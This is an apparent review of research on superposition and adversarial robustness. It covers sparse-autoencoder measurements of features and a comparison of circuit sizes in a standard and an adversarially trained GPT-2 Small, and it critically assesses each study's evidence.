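
### Predicting attacks from interference

Stevinson and colleagues used interference to predict individual perturbations. Their small linear networks receive evidence for several classes and have to name the class with the most. A narrow middle layer forces the classes to overlap. If vᵢ is the direction in which the layer stores evidence for class i, and wᵢ is the direction from which the network reads that class's score, the most efficient ℓ2 attack from class j to class k changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

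vᵢ · (w_k − w_j)

With seven classes in two dimensions, the best attack therefore usually changes the evidence for classes other than the original class and the new one. PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity with the predicted direction of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This isn't surprising, since PGD follows the gradient, which in a linear network points roughly in this direction.

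Removing the overlap is more informative. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

The experiments also bear on underspecification, because they suggest that the data can determine how a network arranges its features or leave it to the random seed. When evidence for different classes occurred independently, networks with different seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred between networks. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

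For vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the classifier and predicted how an attack would change the scores of the eight classes that were neither its source nor its target. When the layer had two dimensions, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.89. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when two activations determine all ten scores, changing one score has to change others. With ten dimensions, attacks still succeeded but the correlation was only 0.16, so interference between classes explains little about the attacks on that network. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that superposition is necessary for fragility, and they leave to later work how adversarial training affects the arrangement of features.

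### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

In the toy networks the experimenters know what the features are. In a trained network they have to find them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each representation x as a sum of a few of them:

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The autoencoder computes the strengths zᵢ from x, and most of them are zero. Training minimises

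‖x − x′‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

where λ sets the penalty for using many entries. Some versions instead keep only the k largest strengths. For the layer with two activations, a good dictionary would have three entries, one each for ears, wheels and water.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, whether each representation was allowed 8, 16 or 32 nonzero entries. Gorton and Lewis conclude that robust training reduced superposition, and say they know of no other change that would lower the reconstruction error.

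The activations of robust networks may vary in fewer directions. In the extreme case where every representation lies on a single line, one dictionary entry can reconstruct them all, whether or not features share that line. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which equalises their average and spread but doesn't remove correlations between them.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the dictionary entries that were active under attack. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. If the attack exploits interference, the count should rise, since the attacker adds a little of many features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may also need more entries for any unusual representation. Nobody has a way to set the level of superposition in a network like ResNet18, so they could not test whether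 reducing it there would improve robustness.

### When robust training adds features

If superposition causes fragility, robust training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction and found that it fails. They trained an autoencoder on a layer, added up the strength of each dictionary entry over many inputs, and divided by the total for all entries to get that entry's share pᵢ. The number of effective features is

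F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives an estimate of superposition. In toy networks, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with superposition measured directly from the weights.

Bereska and colleagues then trained networks with PGD at several budgets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Adversarial training raised the number of effective features by up to 100 per cent with two classes and lowered it by up to 60 per cent with ten. The effect also depended on the size of the network. On MNIST, networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features for any number of classes, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues propose that networks with spare capacity add features that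 help them resist attacks, while networks short of capacity must lose some.

Both changes can occur in the same network. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the last layers grew up to fourfold. The growth in the last layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width. Bereska and colleagues' overall figure for a network weights each layer by its number of parameters. Most of ResNet-18's parameters are in its last layers, so its overall figure mainly reflects those layers.

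This doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis. Their toy networks had to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions, so they were short of capacity by design. Sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes takes much more of a ResNet18's capacity than sorting CIFAR-10 images into ten. The two groups also used different measures, and a network could have both a lower reconstruction error and a higher F.

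F can rise without any new features. If a network goes from using four dictionary entries in shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to using the same four equally, F rises from 2.6 to 4. F also depends on the autoencoder. When the penalty λ was too small, F kept rising as Bereska and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, because the autoencoder split features into ever finer ones. They therefore recommend comparing only networks analysed with identical settings.

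Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, lowered F by up to half in another of their experiments, so a drop in F isn't specific to adversarial training either.

### Which features robust training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, a preprint by the independent researcher Adam Elimadi, attributes the reduced superposition in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks to the loss of non-robust features. Allen-Zhu and Li's purification would be a different cause, since it cleans a network's features without discarding them.

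Elimadi used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if its direction had shrunk to a length below 0.01. At four levels of sparsity between 0.78 and 0.90, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the standard one. Elimadi chose these levels because the difference appears there. When features are more common, both networks drop most of them, and when features are very rare, both keep them all.

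To find out which features disappear, Elimadi built data with 100 features. He multiplied 30 of them by 6 and labeled them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and labeled them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is perfect, but the way Elimadi made the data almost guarantees it. A non-robust feature in these data never exceeds 0.2, while the attacker may change an input by roughly 0.9 or more, enough to erase or imitate any such feature. Ignoring a non-robust feature adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a robust one. The result resembles the cutoff in Tsipras and colleagues' model, in which adversarial training gives no weight to features weaker than the attack. The network is trained to reproduce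 its input and has no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here means small in value rather than useful but fragile. Elimadi acknowledges that his "robust" and "non-robust" labels only approximate Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

The preprint's other explanation, interference between features, is harder to accept. Elimadi measured interference after scaling the directions, but a direction that has shrunk almost to nothing may point anywhere, so its angle to the others is weak evidence of why the network dropped it. The experiment shows that losing features is enough to reduce superposition in a toy network, but not that photographs or text contain features that divide up in this way.

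### A robust GPT-2 Small

Most work with robust models concerns images. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), another preprint, applies the method to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, far smaller than current ones. Elimadi compares the internal features of a standard and a robust version, then the connections each needs for a particular task.

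Words cannot change by a small amount as pixels can, so the attacker changes the embeddings, the vectors into which the model first converts its tokens (words or pieces of words). Each embedding may move an ℓ2 distance of up to 5, 7.5 or 10 per cent of the average embedding's length, and a ten-step PGD attack finds the worst change. The training loss is

(1 − α) · L(clean) + α · L(attacked)

where L is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and α is 0.2 or 0.5. The three budgets and two values of α give six robust models. All six, and a standard control, started from the same published weights and trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order.

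Elimadi had first tried training from scratch, but even the standard model did not learn the task he wanted to study. A version trained against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under ten-step PGD, much like the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step examples. He therefore required that his final models' losses under one-step and ten-step attacks differ by no more than 0.10, and four of the six robust models met this requirement.

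The task was indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". All seven models chose the right name in at least 99.4 per cent of 1,000 prompts. An attack raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.36 for the most robust model, which had a budget of 10 per cent and an α of 0.5, and by 1.64 for the standard model. The attack typically cut the probability of the correct next token to about 70 per cent of its clean value in the robust model and to about a fifth in the standard model. These figures measure resistance to changed embeddings, which usually correspond to no real text, rather than resistance to changed wording.

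Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the activations entering the eighth block of each model. Each dictionary had 12,288 entries for 768 dimensions, with an average of 32 active per token. The reconstruction error was 2.65 per cent lower for the robust model, a small but consistent difference across three random seeds. The error didn't follow robustness closely. Two of the six robust models were almost equally robust, but their errors differed by about 70 per cent of the gap in error between the standard model and the most robust one.

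The number of dictionary entries in use tracked robustness much more closely. On the name task, 1,612 entries were active at the relevant words in the standard model and 1,196 in the most robust one. Elimadi also estimated how much each entry contributed to the choice of name. It took 343 entries to account for 90 per cent of the total in the standard model and 276 in the robust one. All three seeds gave the same ordering.

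### Counting the connections

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour to a stated degree. To recover circuits from GPT-2 Small, Elimadi treated the model as a graph of 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. The graph's 32,491 edges are the connections among these components and the model's input and output.

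1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted one in which the two names have changed places.
2. For each edge, use gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for the right name would change if the edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Keep the k edges with the largest estimated effects, and give every other edge its corrupted value.
4. Measure Y, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, and compute the faithfulness

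F(k) = ( Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted) ) / ( Y(clean) − Y(corrupted) )

If Y is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 3.2 with the circuit, faithfulness is (3.2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 90 per cent. The table gives the results for 200 prompts.

| Edges kept | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, robust |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
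| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 70 per cent faithfulness, the standard model needs 512 edges and the robust one needs 1,000. At 80 and 85 per cent, both need 1,000. The robust model needs fewer edges only above that level. At 90 per cent, it needs 1,000 and the standard model needs 4,000. At 95 per cent, it needs 2,000 and the standard model needs 16,000, about half of the whole graph. A model with fewer active dictionary entries therefore doesn't reliably have a smaller circuit.

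The exact ratios are uncertain because Elimadi tested only the sizes in the table and some smaller ones. To reach 90 per cent faithfulness, the robust circuit needs between 512 and 1,000 edges and the standard one between 2,000 and 4,000, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 8. The standard model's faithfulness is also almost flat from 1,000 to 8,000 edges, so a small measurement error could greatly change the number of edges it appears to need.

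The eightfold difference at 95 per cent is especially fragile because the robust model reaches 97 per cent with 2,000 edges but drops to 92 per cent with 4,000. If faithfulness had to stay above 95 per cent as the circuit grew, the figures would be 8,000 and 16,000 edges, a twofold difference. The fourfold difference at 90 per cent would remain.

Elimadi repeated the measurement on the other robust models. All four that passed his check needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90 per cent faithfulness and 2,000 for 95 per cent. He compared all four with the same standard model, so if that model is unusual, every comparison is affected. A second pair, trained on a different collection of web text, has its own standard model. In that pair, the robust model needed 1,000 edges for 90 per cent faithfulness and the standard model needed 4,000. For 95 per cent, they needed 2,000 and 8,000. The agreement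 between the two pairs is encouraging, but he did not train any standard model with several seeds or repeat the measurement with other prompts.

The two models performed equally well only on the name task. In a second task, the model is given the year something began, such as 1732, and has to produce a later year for its end. The robust model's circuit was smaller there too, needing 2,000 edges to reach 95 per cent faithfulness where the standard model's needed 8,000. But the robust model scored 0.44 on the task, compared with 0.67 for the standard model, and its circuit may be smaller because a weaker ability needs fewer connections.

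### Fewer features, or features easier to find

A robust network may look simpler because it represents fewer features, or because it represents the same features in a form that the researchers' tools can find more easily. A lower reconstruction error fits both explanations, as does the smaller number of active dictionary entries in the robust GPT-2. Both dictionaries use about 32 entries per token on average, so the smaller total may mean only that different prompts activate the same entries more often.

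The circuits raise the same problem. Elimadi's method estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and these estimates are more accurate when a network's output changes almost linearly. Lee and colleagues found that robust image classifiers are close to linear within the attack budget. If the robust GPT-2 is also close to linear, the method may rank its edges more accurately and so recover a smaller circuit, even if the smallest possible circuits are the same size in both models. Underestimating some important edges could explain the long flat stretch in the standard model's results.

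Measuring each edge's effect directly would help to settle this. One would replace the value of each edge in turn, rerun the model, and rank the edges by how much the output changes. With 32,491 edges, this takes much more computing than estimating the effects from gradients, but measuring a sample of edges would show whether the gradient estimates are worse for the standard model. If they are, and the robust model's advantage disappears when edges are ranked by measured effect, then its circuit was only easier to find.

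For features, one could choose a property known to be present or absent in each input and train a linear classifier to detect it from each network's activations. If the classifier works on the standard network but not on the robust one, the robust network has probably dropped the property, or at least no longer represents it as a direction. If it works on both, but only the robust network's dictionary has an entry for the property, the feature has become easier to find. Bereska and colleagues suggest training a single autoencoder on both networks, which would show directly which entries only one of them uses.

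Elimadi's comparison also lacks a control trained with random changes to the embeddings, so either outcome could result from noise in general.
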